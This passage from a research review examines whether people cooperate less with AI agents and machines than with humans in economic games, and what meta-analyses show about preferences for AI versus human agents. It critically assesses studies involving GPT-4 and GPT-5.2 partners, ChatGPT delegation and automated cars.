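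Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that players believed what made selfishness easier to justify. The large difference between players and onlookers, who had nothing to justify, fits that conclusion, but some of the difference could be because a different research assistant coded the written answers in each study. Players also gave their answers after making their choices, so the belief may have excused their selfishness afterwards without causing it.

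This finding complicates the interpretation of algorithm exploitation, because participants who are told nothing about a machine's earnings may not think of those earnings neutrally. It also suggests a remedy for the drop in cooperation that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found when people knew they were playing a bot. Those participants had been told nothing about the bot's payoffs, so a designer could disclose that the partner is a machine and say which person benefits when it does well.

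#### When the machine plays for a person

Giving a machine's earnings to a beneficiary doesn't always stop people from exploiting it. In the American replication of the Trust game, participants still exploited an AI whose earnings went to an institution. They may have cared less about an unnamed institution than about a person. The dictator game also shows only whether people will share, whereas the second player in the Trust game decides whether to repay someone who took a risk.

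In a laboratory experiment in Castellón, Spain, Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues had people play the prisoner's dilemma with a human or a machine that played on behalf of a real person. They measured beliefs and emotions as well as choices, in both single games and repeated games with a fixed number of rounds. In the single games, participants were as likely to cooperate with the machine as with a human. In the repeated games, they cooperated less with the machine and were more likely to defect against it while expecting it to cooperate.

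The single games are the closest match to those of Karpus and colleagues, and the lack of a gap is consistent with Americans having exploited the AI mainly because nobody lost by it. But the Spanish experiment also differed in country and setting, so we cannot conclude from it that the beneficiary explains the different result. Testing that would require some participants to play an AI that earns money for a person and others to play the same AI with no beneficiary, with all of them predicting its choice.

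In the repeated games, a person lost out whenever a participant exploited the machine, so concern for whoever receives the money does not explain the results. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues likewise found no significant gap in the first round and a clear one from the second. When a game is repeated, people may also defect because they expect a machine to keep cooperating after a human would have retaliated. Asking participants to predict the partner's next move does not measure this belief. An experimenter would have to ask what they think the partner will do *after* they defect.

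## Games with language-model partners that can talk

A machine that can send messages can state in advance how it will respond to a defection, which may correct a belief that it will keep cooperating whatever the other player does. It can also offer to cooperate. The messages are not binding, so they can raise cooperation only by changing what the players expect of each other or feel they owe each other.

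Talking beforehand is one of the most reliable ways to increase cooperation between people. It can help with simple machines too. Anwar and Georgalos note that prewritten messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation with the program that Crandall and colleagues tested. A language model can also reply to whatever the other player writes.

### Helpful, fair and selfish agents

Wang and colleagues ran their experiment in spring 2024 with 1,152 students at five Chinese universities. Each student played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner every time. Before choosing, each player sent two messages to the other. Half the students knew from the start whether their partners were "humans" or "intelligent machines", and the other half knew only that a partner could be either. In each half, 144 students played with humans and 144 with each of three AI agents.

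All three agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and had the same instructions apart from a short description of their character. No agent was told to cooperate or defect. The last column of the table shows, in standard deviations, how much less the students cooperated with each openly identified agent than with humans.

| Agent | Described as | What it did | Shortfall in human cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
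| Cooperative | Wanting both players to earn as much as possible | Almost always cooperated | 0.52 |
| Fair | Putting its own earnings first, but caring about fairness and the partner | Usually cooperated | 0.11 |
| Selfish | Caring only about its own earnings | Usually defected | 0.97 |

The fair agent's shortfall was the only one that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.3). The same pattern appears in the first version of the paper, *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (2024), and in the published article, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*.

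The non-significant difference does not prove that people cooperated equally with the fair agent and with humans. With 144 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 standard deviations less cooperation with the fair agent to 0.12 more. A shortfall of 0.34 would be about two-thirds as large as the cooperative agent's. The interval is probably too narrow, because the students in the human group played each other and so influenced each other's choices. To show that two rates are practically equal, researchers have to decide beforehand what range of differences is too small to matter, then find that the whole interval lies within it.

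The evidence that the fair agent did better than the cooperative one is much stronger, because the gap between them is about 0.4 standard deviations, more than three standard errors. All three agents could converse fluently, so being able to talk was not enough for an agent to get as much cooperation as a human partner did.

The same students also played ten rounds without messages, either before or after the rounds with them, but Wang and colleagues report only the rounds with messages. The paper therefore does not show how large the machine penalty was without messages, or how much the talking contributed.

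### How a promise can matter in a single game

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 70 points if they cooperate and 40 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 80 and the other gets 10. Defecting therefore gains a player 10 points against a partner who cooperates and 30 against one who defects. In the version that Karpus and colleagues used, defecting gained 30 points either way.

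A player who cares only about points should ignore any promise and defect. But suppose a player would give up *c* points to avoid the guilt of cheating a cooperative partner. If she thinks the partner will cooperate with probability *p*, she does better by cooperating when

*p* × (*c* − 10) > (1 − *p*) × 30.

The one-shot games showed that people feel less guilt about exploiting machines, so let *c* be 40 for a human partner and 20 for a machine. The table shows how confident she has to be that the partner will cooperate.

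| Partner | Wang and colleagues' points | Karpus and colleagues' points |
|---|---|---|
| Human (*c* = 40) | More than 50% | More than 75% |
| Machine (*c* = 20) | More than 75% | No level is enough |

If she is 60% confident in both partners, she will cooperate only with the human. A convincing promise from the machine could raise her confidence in it above 75%, and she would then cooperate with it too. With the points in the last column, no promise could make her cooperate with the machine, because she would rather have the extra 30 points than avoid the guilt.

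However, this calculation does not explain one of the results. The cooperative agent kept its promises, so after a few rounds the students had good reason to expect it to cooperate. They should have cooperated with it at least as often as with the fair agent, which sometimes broke its promises.

### Broken promises

Students and agents of all three kinds usually agreed to cooperate. The fair agent reached such agreements more often than human pairs did. Students broke their promises more often with agents overall than with humans, though less often with the fair agent than with the other two. The fair agent may therefore have matched human partners partly by securing more promises, which made up for students breaking them more often.

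Wang and colleagues also fitted a curve relating each student's cooperation to how often the agents broke their promises to that student. If the model is a standard logistic one, the published coefficients imply that cooperation is highest when agents break about 18% of their promises and lowest when they break around 90%. A student who would cooperate half the time with agents that never broke a promise would cooperate 56% of the time at the highest point and about 29% of the time at the lowest.

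The researchers explain the peak by *strong reciprocity*, a willingness to cooperate but also to stop when others don't. Game theory experts who read the fair agent's written reasoning mostly attributed its broken promises to a fear of being cheated or a dislike of ending up with less than its partner. A partner like this may seem to have interests of its own, which gives people a reason to treat it fairly. If only points mattered, a partner that sometimes defects would give people more reason to defect, so the explanation has to involve how people feel about such a partner.

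But the curve does not show that breaking a few promises *causes* people to cooperate more. It combines data from all three agents, and much of the data at zero comes from the cooperative agent. The rise from zero to 18% therefore largely reflects differences between the cooperative agent and the fair one, and the two also wrote different messages. A better test would use one agent with the same messages throughout and vary only how often it kept its promises.

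The cooperative agent's poor result looks more like algorithm exploitation. Students rated this agent as more trustworthy, likeable, cooperative and fair than human partners, yet they cooperated with it less, so reported trust would have been a bad guide to their behaviour. The agent's shortfall was much smaller, at 0.19 standard deviations, among students who knew only that their partner might be a machine, perhaps because people hesitate to take advantage of a generous partner who might be human. However, these students may also have cooperated less with real humans, which would shrink the shortfall even if they treated the agent the same way.

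### Beliefs about what other people do

After the games, students estimated how often the other participants in their group had cooperated, and earned a bonus if they chose the right range. These estimates predicted a student's own cooperation better than any rating of the partner did. Students who had played with fair agents gave the highest estimates, 0.65 standard deviations above those in the human group. Of the students who had played with cooperative agents, some expected the other participants to return the agents' cooperation, and some expected them to exploit it.

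With human partners, this link is easy to understand because the other participants were also the student's possible partners, so someone who thought they usually defected had good reason to fear being cheated. With AI partners, the other participants were people facing the same kind of agent, and their choices had no effect on the student's points. Wang and colleagues interpret the estimates as beliefs about a *social norm*, meaning what people normally do in a situation and think they should do. Someone who believes that most people treat a machine fairly may feel uncomfortable treating it unfairly.

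The students gave their estimates after making all their choices, so their choices could also have influenced their estimates. People often assume that others act as they do, and a student who had cooperated throughout might have guessed that others had too.

The published test statistic for the link is nearly twice as large for AI partners (*z* = 19.0) as for human ones (*z* = 10.4), mostly because the AI analysis had a larger sample. It included three groups instead of one, and tripling the sample would by itself raise a *z* of 10.4 to about 18.

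Even students with similar beliefs about how often others cooperated acted differently with fair agents than with humans. Among those who thought others cooperated 40% to 60% of the time, cooperation was 0.87 standard deviations lower with fair agents. At some other levels of belief, the difference was not significant. The fair agent seems to have matched human partners overall because more of the students who met it believed that cooperation was normal. If so, the machine penalty was still present, but more optimistic beliefs offset it.

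### GPT-5.2 in a repeated game

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, nobody met the same partner twice, so a promise could cover only one choice. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 students in the UK play seven repeated games, each with a new partner. After every round, a game had an 80% chance of continuing, for an expected length of five rounds. The AI partner was GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, and participants knew it was an AI chatbot.

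Expectations matter more directly here because they affect which strategy earns more. Each player got 30 points when both cooperated and 17 when both defected. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got nothing. The table shows a player's expected total for a whole game under two strategies: always defecting, and *grim trigger*, which means cooperating until the partner defects and defecting from then on.

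| | Partner uses grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player uses grim trigger** | 150 | 68 |
| **Player always defects** | 105 | 85 |

Grim trigger earns 45 points more than always defecting when the partner also uses grim trigger, and 17 points less when the partner always defects. It is the better choice if the player thinks the partner is more than 27% likely (17/62) to use it. Even a purely selfish player therefore has reason to cooperate after a message that makes the partner seem likely to use grim trigger.

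Three groups played with GPT-5.2. One never chatted with it, one chatted once before each game, and one chatted before every round. A fourth group played with human partners and chatted before every round. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

| Partner and chat | People | First round of each game | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 58% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before the game | 72 | 92% | 84% |
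| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 54 | 89% | 85% |
| Human, chat before every round | 54 | 83% | 76% |

A single exchange of messages produced almost all of the increase in cooperation. It raised cooperation even in the first round, before players had seen any moves in that game, which is consistent with the messages changing players' expectations. GPT-5.2 opened by cooperating in at least 89% of games in every group, so the increase came from the human players.

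Without chat, people could learn the same thing more slowly. Both players cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three. With chat, the rate was around 80% from the beginning.

#### More cooperation than with humans?

Participants who chatted before every round cooperated 8.4 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with humans (*p* = 0.051). The 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 17 points, and in the last three games the difference was only 3 points. These results show no sign of a machine penalty when people can chat, and are only weak evidence that people prefer the machine. Anwar and Georgalos also report a 14-point difference in how often both players cooperated. That figure is a weaker measure of how people treat machines, because it also depends on how often GPT-5.2 cooperated.

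The groups also differed in where they played and how long they could chat. Participants who chatted with GPT-5.2 played at Lancaster, while those with human partners and those without chat played at Birmingham. The chat window before each round stayed open for 120 seconds with GPT-5.2, partly to allow for slow responses, and for 40 seconds with a human. The researchers consider the two student populations comparable. A difference between universities is unlikely to explain the 35-point effect of chatting, but it could easily explain an 8-point difference between partners.

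Changing the human comparison group reversed the study's conclusion. In a version dated March 2026, Anwar and Georgalos had no human pairs of their own and used data from an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in which people who chatted before every round cooperated about 90% of the time. Anwar and Georgalos concluded that people do not come to trust an AI as they trust each other. Their own human group, added later, cooperated 76% of the time. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the earlier experiment had a 10% chance of misreporting each move, which changed the expected payoffs.

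#### Strategies against humans and against the AI

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies people used by finding the mixture of strategies that best fit everyone's choices, allowing for occasional mistakes. *Tit-for-tat* means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's previous move.

| Strategy | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, chat before the game | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
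|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Two other conditional strategies | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

When players could chat before every round, their most common strategy was tit-for-tat against humans and unconditional cooperation against GPT-5.2. The researchers conclude that people reciprocate with humans but cooperate unconditionally with the AI. People might see no need to watch a partner that states a simple rule and then follows it.

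That conclusion goes beyond the data. The drop in tit-for-tat is clear (*p* = 0.001), but the rise in unconditional cooperation is not quite significant (*p* = 0.06). More than half of the people who chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round still fitted a strategy that depends on earlier rounds.

These strategies are also hard to tell apart because unconditional cooperators, tit-for-tat players and grim-trigger players all make the same moves until someone defects. Only rounds that follow a defection can distinguish them, and these made up 29% of rounds between humans but 16% of rounds with GPT-5.2. The model rarely defected first, so players who would have retaliated might never have had a reason to, and would then look like unconditional cooperators.

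#### What the players wrote

The messages suggest that people did not need to discuss strategy to cooperate. When humans chatted with each other, the typical contribution was two words long, and only 3% of contributions stated an identifiable rule for playing the game. GPT-5.2 wrote longer messages that often stated a rule, such as answering a defection with a defection in the next round. People who wrote to GPT-5.2 before a game stated a rule 21% of the time.

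Players mostly did what they said they would. Counting people and GPT-5.2 together, players who said they would cooperate if their partner did so kept their word in 94% to 98% of the cases where the partner cooperated. Those who threatened to punish a defection did so only half the time. It was therefore usually reasonable to believe an offer to cooperate, but players who ignored a threat would often have gone unpunished.

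### When ChatGPT decides for another person

A large study without any chat found the opposite result. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, tested how people respond when a language model makes their partner's decision. The partner was a real person who would receive the money, but ChatGPT could choose on that person's behalf. The 2,905 participants in the main experiment, recruited online in the UK, played five games:

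- In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide 10 units of money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer.
- In the *trust game*, one player can send 2 units, which the researchers triple, and the other decides how much of the 6 to return.
- In the *prisoner's dilemma*, both players get 5 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If only one defects, that player gets 8 and the other gets 1.
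- In the *Stag Hunt*, both get 8 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1.
- In the *coordination game*, each player picks one of five planets, and both earn more if they pick the same one.

In two of the three main conditions, participants made separate decisions for when their partner chose personally and for when ChatGPT chose on the partner's behalf. Chance determined whether ChatGPT took over in one condition, while the partner could choose to delegate in the other. The table combines these two conditions.

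| Decision | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sent money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Amount returned in the trust game, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picked the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Amount offered in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Lowest offer accepted in the ultimatum game | 4.12 | 4.17 |

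All the differences were statistically significant, though the last was tiny. Dvorak and colleagues suggest that a general lack of trust is the most natural explanation, but say they cannot identify the cause.

The games allow some inferences because people had different reasons to worry in each. Nobody can exploit a partner in the coordination game, so the 9-point fall suggests that participants were less sure what ChatGPT would pick. In the Stag Hunt, players gain nothing by exploiting a cooperative partner, so pessimism about ChatGPT is again the likeliest reason for the fall. But pessimism cannot explain why participants returned less in the trust game when ChatGPT had made the decision to trust. There, they seem to have felt less obliged to reciprocate. Both low expectations and weaker obligation therefore seem to matter, whereas Karpus and colleagues found little sign of low expectations.

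The pessimism was only partly justified. ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the Stag Hunt. But in the trust game it tended to return little, so people had good reason to send it less money. It also rarely picked the most popular planet.

#### When people do not know who is deciding

In the third condition, partners could secretly delegate to ChatGPT, so participants made only one decision for each situation. Dvorak and colleagues combined all seven decisions into an index on which higher scores generally mean choices that lead to higher payoffs. In the groups where participants could not customise ChatGPT, the average score was 0.69 when they knew their partner was deciding personally, 0.65 when the decision had been randomly assigned to ChatGPT, and 0.71 when they did not know whether the partner or ChatGPT was deciding.

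The last score is surprisingly high. Participants expected others to delegate, and when delegation was secret, people delegated in 41% of decisions. Someone who mixed the two kinds of behaviour in that proportion would score about 0.67. Dvorak and colleagues conclude that people who are unsure behave as if they were dealing with a human.

Alternatively, asking participants to answer separately for a human and for ChatGPT may have suggested that the answers ought to differ. Participants in the secret condition had no such cue. The studies by Wang and colleagues and by Anwar and Georgalos avoided this problem, because each participant met only one type of partner.

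### What could explain the conflict

The three studies differ in too many ways for any single comparison to identify the cause. The last row of the table shows how much more a player in the prisoner's dilemma earns by exploiting a cooperative partner than by cooperating too.

| | Wang and colleagues | Anwar and Georgalos | Dvorak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Before every choice | Before each game or round, except in one group | None |
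| Same partner again | No | Yes, for five rounds on average | No |
| Saw results between choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Role of the AI | Partner | Partner | Decides for another participant |
| Gain from exploitation | 14% | 23% | 60% |

Communication is the most obvious candidate. Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov (2025), in *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models*, also found that it raises cooperation with language models in single games. But messages raise cooperation between humans too, so this finding alone doesn't show that they remove a machine penalty. Showing that would take four groups, with human and AI partners each tested with and without chat. Anwar and Georgalos had no human pairs without chat. Wang and colleagues collected the necessary data but report only half of them.

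Seeing results may matter more than playing repeatedly with the same partner. Repetition does not seem necessary, since Wang and colleagues' fair agent did well in single games, and it isn't sufficient, since the penalty lasted for 50 rounds in earlier experiments without chat. Dvorak and colleagues' participants never found out that ChatGPT always cooperated, and the researchers warn that their findings may not apply once people can correct their mistaken expectations. But learning that a machine always cooperates can also encourage people to exploit it, as probably happened with Wang and colleagues' cooperative agent.

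ChatGPT's role of playing for a real person is a less promising explanation. Von Schenk and colleagues found that people share more with a machine when a person receives its earnings, so this role should have increased cooperation. The fall also appeared when ChatGPT took over by chance, and the partner's choice to delegate did not significantly reduce generosity, so resentment of partners who handed over their decisions is not a promising explanation either.

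Experience with chatbots did not reduce the negative reactions in Dvorak and colleagues' sample, where nearly half the participants had used ChatGPT. Whether someone had used ChatGPT is a crude measure of experience, since it groups people who had tried it once with daily users. The study used a version of ChatGPT from January 2023, months after its launch, while Anwar and Georgalos ran their sessions in 2026. People may have become more comfortable with chatbots in general over those three years, and comparing users with non-users in the earlier sample could not detect that.

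Differences in how much people can gain by exploiting a partner have received less attention, but they fit the results. In Wang and colleagues' game, cheating a cooperative partner added only 10 points to 70, so even a slight reluctance to cheat a machine could outweigh the gain. In Anwar and Georgalos's game, cheating also risked retaliation in later rounds. The reward for cheating was much larger in the prisoner's dilemmas used by Dvorak and colleagues and by Karpus and colleagues, and both studies found less cooperation with the machine. A promise may reassure people that a machine will cooperate, but it doesn't reduce what they can gain by exploiting it.

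## How the gap varies with the task and the kind of machine

People cooperated less with machines in some of these games but not in others, and no single experiment can show which result is typical. A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Each study compared people's preferences for AI and for humans in a particular setting. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that there were 93 settings, including cancer diagnosis.

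### When people prefer the machine

Qin and colleagues proposed that people prefer AI to humans only when they think the AI is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. When both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 (0.37 to 0.63).

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting. They are reluctant to let it diagnose skin cancer or recommend films, even though it can do both at least as well as people, because they want someone to consider their own case or taste.

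The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* divides the studies into four groups. In the table, positive numbers mean people preferred AI. The range should contain the results of about 80% of comparable new studies.

| AI seems more capable? | Personal treatment needed? | Preference for AI, without eight outliers | 80% range | Preference for AI, better-quality studies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
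| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 | −0.39 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 | −0.44 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 | −0.67 |

The pattern holds well on average, but individual studies vary widely. Even under the best conditions for AI, roughly one comparable study in five should find a preference for humans. The effects of the two objections to AI also don't seem to add together, since the third row doesn't show the strongest aversion in either column.

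Some single experiments fit this pattern. Maehigashi and colleagues' participants, for instance, initially trusted an AI more than a human at arithmetic but not at recognising emotions. However, emotion itself may not make people averse to AI. When Qin and colleagues sorted tasks by how emotional they were instead of by the need for personal treatment, people were no more averse to a capable AI in emotional tasks (0.18) than in unemotional ones (0.07). Neither figure differed reliably from zero.

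The framework describes what people think, but coders rather than participants rated capability and personal treatment. MIT Sloan points out that people in the same setting can disagree. A recruiter may see ranking CVs as impersonal work that AI does well, while the applicants find it very personal. Coders may also judge AI's abilities differently from participants in the older studies, which go back to 2000. The meta-analysis therefore shows which kinds of task go with a preference for AI, but it is weaker evidence about the beliefs behind that preference.

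It also doesn't test the machine penalty. The studies deal mainly with advice, decisions and services and include none of the cooperation games described earlier.

### Generosity, strategy and trust

*We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2022), a review of 138 experiments on how people interact with automated agents, is a better starting point for behaviour in games. Its 2020 version concludes that people behave more rationally towards machines than towards humans and respond less emotionally and socially. Anwar and Georgalos note that the review also found that people cooperate less with machines and do less *mentalising* (working out what a partner thinks or wants).

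"Rational" here presumably means what it usually does in economics, choosing whatever best serves one's own interests. More rational behaviour should produce a machine penalty in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but not in a Stag Hunt with a partner who is likely to cooperate, which is roughly what Karpus and colleagues found. Less mentalising could also contribute, because people who don't think about why a machine cooperated are unlikely to see its choice as a kindness they should return.

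Zhou and colleagues estimated the size of some of these differences by pooling studies in which participants dealt with one partner at a time. A negative number means a weaker response to the machine.

| Response | Studies | Difference in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping or sharing | 9 | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Moral engagement, including guilt | 8 | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
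| Seeing the partner as acting intentionally | 11 | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 |
| Holding the partner responsible | 12 | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | 13 | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 |

The gap in helping and sharing is large and fairly consistent across studies. Since trusting behaviour was almost the same with both kinds of partner, people seem to hold back from machines mainly when being generous means giving something up. Von Schenk and colleagues' dictator game, in which expectations of the partner played no part, appears typical in this respect.

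The small gap in strategic choices is harder to interpret because the category covers economic games in general, and opposite effects could cancel out. A player who becomes more self-interested may cooperate less in one game and accept a poor offer more readily in another. If about half of people cooperate, a gap of 0.09 standard deviations is 4 or 5 percentage points, compared with 13 points in Karpus and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma.

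#### Who makes the decision

Anwar and Georgalos report that Chugunova and Sele also found that responses depend on how decision-making power is divided between the person and the machine. Another meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), supports this. It combined 440 results on how consumers respond to AI and found an average preference for humans of 0.21 standard deviations. Their detailed results, in *Descriptive Statistics*, show a preference for humans of 0.28 when the AI had extensive autonomy and only 0.05 when its autonomy was limited.

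The gap also depends on the human's expertise. People preferred a human expert to AI by 0.27 standard deviations but had no preference between AI and a non-expert. This could partly explain why studies disagree about whether people are averse to algorithms, since four-fifths of the results came from comparisons with an expert.

People also preferred humans by 0.23 when the AI performed equally well, so a difference in performance can't be the only cause. When the AI performed better, the preference for humans was 0.11 and not statistically significant. But most of the results came from studies where Zehnle and colleagues could not classify the AI's relative performance, so participants' own assumptions about its ability may have influenced those results.

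### Attitudes and behaviour

Qin and colleagues found that the preference for AI was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. In *Automated Versus Human Agents*, Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026) combined 943 results from 327 studies of machines in customer-facing roles. Customers judged machines less favourably than human staff but chose or bought from them about as often, which seems at first to be the opposite of what Qin and colleagues found.

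Both findings could be true if behaviour is less sensitive than attitudes to whether the agent is a machine. People would then show a weaker preference in their choices than in what they say, whether they favour AI or humans. For example, someone may like a human adviser better but still take the machine's advice because it is quicker to get. But if Qin and colleagues' result also applies where people prefer humans, the two studies conflict.

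Gelbrich and colleagues describe machines as equivalent to humans in their effect on behaviour, which is a little stronger than their data allow. They treat a correlation of −0.1 or weaker as equivalent. For behaviour towards the agent, such as choosing it, the estimate was −0.02, with a confidence interval from about −0.12 to 0.07. The interval was similar for behaviour towards the company, such as buying from it, so a disadvantage slightly larger than their threshold remains possible in both cases. A study of tourists, summarised by NUAA, a university in Nanjing, found the reverse pattern, in which neutral opinions of AI agents did not lead people to choose them.

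The size of the gap can also depend on whether the same participants judge both AI and humans. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the preference for humans was 0.38 when they did and 0.19 when different participants judged each. Dvorak and colleagues may therefore have enlarged the gap by asking each participant about both a human partner and ChatGPT.

### Robots, chatbots and other software

Gelbrich and colleagues compared three kinds of machine with human staff. *Robots* have physical bodies, *chatbots* hold conversations on a screen or by voice, and *algorithms* turn a request into an answer without a conversation. The table shows their correlations converted into approximate standard deviations.

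| How customers responded, compared with human staff | Robots | Chatbots | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the agent humanlike | −1.66 | −0.30 | −0.80 |
| Found the agent warm | −0.83 | −0.11 | −0.34 |
| Found the agent competent | −0.41 | −0.27 | −0.17 |
| All responses combined | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.21 |

Robots did worst overall, but they differed clearly from the other machines only in humanlikeness and warmth. Customers can see that a robot is not human, whereas a chatbot's messages look much like a person's.

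Design and setting changed these results. A more humanlike appearance improved responses to robots but generally worsened responses to chatbots. In embarrassing situations, such as buying an antifungal treatment, the researchers' model predicts that customers will respond about 0.6 standard deviations better to a chatbot than to a human. All three kinds of machine also did better relative to humans when the outcome was bad for the customer, as Garvey and colleagues found with disappointing offers.

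Other meta-analyses disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found that people preferred humans to robots by 0.83 standard deviations, and to other kinds of AI by 0.24 or less. Qin and colleagues found that people's preference for AI was stronger when the AI was a physical robot than when it was an algorithm. The results may differ because participants were asked different questions in the underlying studies. For example, a customer might find a delivery robot cold but still be happy to have it bring the food.

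There are enough robot studies to support the claim that robots seem less warm than people, but too few to support a general claim about whether people rely on robots less. Only 13 of Zehnle and colleagues' 440 results concern robots, and only about eight of the 83 articles in Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis refer to physical robots in their titles. Gelbrich and colleagues had 264 results on robots, but only 16 of those concern behaviour.

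Many studies also ask participants to imagine the machine. Only 30% of the studies in Gelbrich and colleagues' meta-analysis involved a real interaction; the rest described a scenario. Zhou and colleagues found that participants who imagined the interaction rated machines 0.71 standard deviations lower than humans on qualities such as empathy and attention to the customer's needs. When participants actually interacted with a partner, the difference disappeared (0.08 in the machine's favour). The studies of imagined interactions may have covered different qualities and situations, but they are a poor guide to how people respond when they meet a machine.

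The effect of a physical body is uncertain even in studies of real interactions. Zhou and colleagues found that people rated physical machines 0.67 standard deviations less competent than humans, compared with 0.23 for virtual ones. But people usually meet physical robots face to face, and robots usually look different from the human in the comparison. Both factors were also associated with a larger gap, and the researchers had too few studies to test them together.

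The pooled data are even less informative about conversational models such as GPT-5.2. Zhou and colleagues found no studies of generative AI that met their criteria. Gelbrich and colleagues stopped searching in June 2023, about seven months after the launch of ChatGPT, so their "chatbots" are mostly older systems. The average for those systems is a poor basis for predicting how people will treat a partner that can discuss a promise or explain why it defected.

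### From testbeds to real work

Most of the evidence comes from short experiments. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 studies of people working with AI, published between 2015 and 2025. It reports that since 2020 research has shifted from demonstrations in controlled settings towards applied work with higher stakes. Common subjects were games, aviation, military operations, emergency response and healthcare. The studies examined team performance most often, followed by trust.

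The reviewed studies include laboratory experiments and simulations as well as fieldwork, so a study with a military or medical subject did not necessarily take place at a base or in a hospital. Someone scouting for explosives on a computer screen, for example, faces no real danger. The researchers did not formally assess the quality of each study, because the methods were too varied for a single scale.

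The review maps what researchers have studied and does not compare the size of the effect in the laboratory with its size at work. Zehnle and colleagues found nearly the same preference for humans in field settings (0.25) as elsewhere (0.21). But only 21 of their results came from the field, and the interval for the difference runs from about 0.23 smaller in the field to 0.31 larger. The gap in the field could therefore be twice as large as elsewhere, or absent.

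Short studies are another obstacle, because someone who works with the same system every day sees far more of its behaviour than a participant does in half an hour. Colleagues or managers may also expect that person to use the system whether they trust it or not. Kargarnovin and colleagues call for studies that follow teams over time in their normal surroundings. These could show whether a gap due to prior expectations closes with experience, as the updating model in the first section predicts.

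### Do drivers yield less to automated cars?

As mentioned in the first section, drivers are more willing to refuse the right of way to an autonomous vehicle than to a human driver, which looks like an everyday case of the machine penalty. None of the meta-analyses estimates the size of this effect. Zehnle and colleagues found a strong preference for humans in transport (0.80), but that figure is based on seven results about consumers. The articles on self-driving cars in Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis cover trust in the car and passengers' preferences, not how other drivers treat it.

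Passengers' trust in automated cars is a poor guide to how other drivers will treat them, because a driver who trusts a car to stop may pull out in front of it. Suppose a driver in the game of Chicken thinks that 30% of human drivers would give way, but 90% of automated cars would. With Karpus and colleagues' points, yielding and pushing ahead would earn the following on average:

| Other vehicle | Points for yielding | Points for pushing ahead |
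|---|---|---|
| Human driver (30% give way) | 35 | 30 |
| Automated car (90% give way) | 65 | 90 |

The driver should yield to the human and push ahead of the automated car, even without caring any less about the people inside it.

If automated cars brake earlier or leave larger gaps, other drivers will have more chances to pull out, whatever they believe about the car. Counting how often drivers refuse to yield would therefore not be enough to show that they treat automated cars differently *because* they are automated. A good test would follow the label design from the first section, keeping the car, driving style and junction the same and varying only whether the car carried visible signs of being automated.

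### What pooling cannot settle

Journals may be more likely to publish studies that find a difference between humans and machines, which would make the average difference in a meta-analysis too large. Qin and colleagues checked for this in their meta-analysis. Where personal treatment mattered, published results were 0.83 standard deviations less favourable to AI than unpublished ones if AI seemed less capable, but 0.82 more favourable if AI seemed more capable. A preference among journals for evidence of aversion to AI would not by itself explain both results.

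Neither Gelbrich and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues found any sign of serious publication bias. But Zhou and colleagues checked only responses with at least ten studies, so they did not check helping and sharing (nine studies) or moral engagement (eight), which show two of the clearest differences in their data. They also did not search for unpublished work.

Technology changed over the years these studies were published, so the table groups Zehnle and colleagues' results by publication date. Negative numbers again mean a preference for humans. The last period ends in 2023.

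| Published | All responses | Judgements | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | No estimate |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| Since 2020 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

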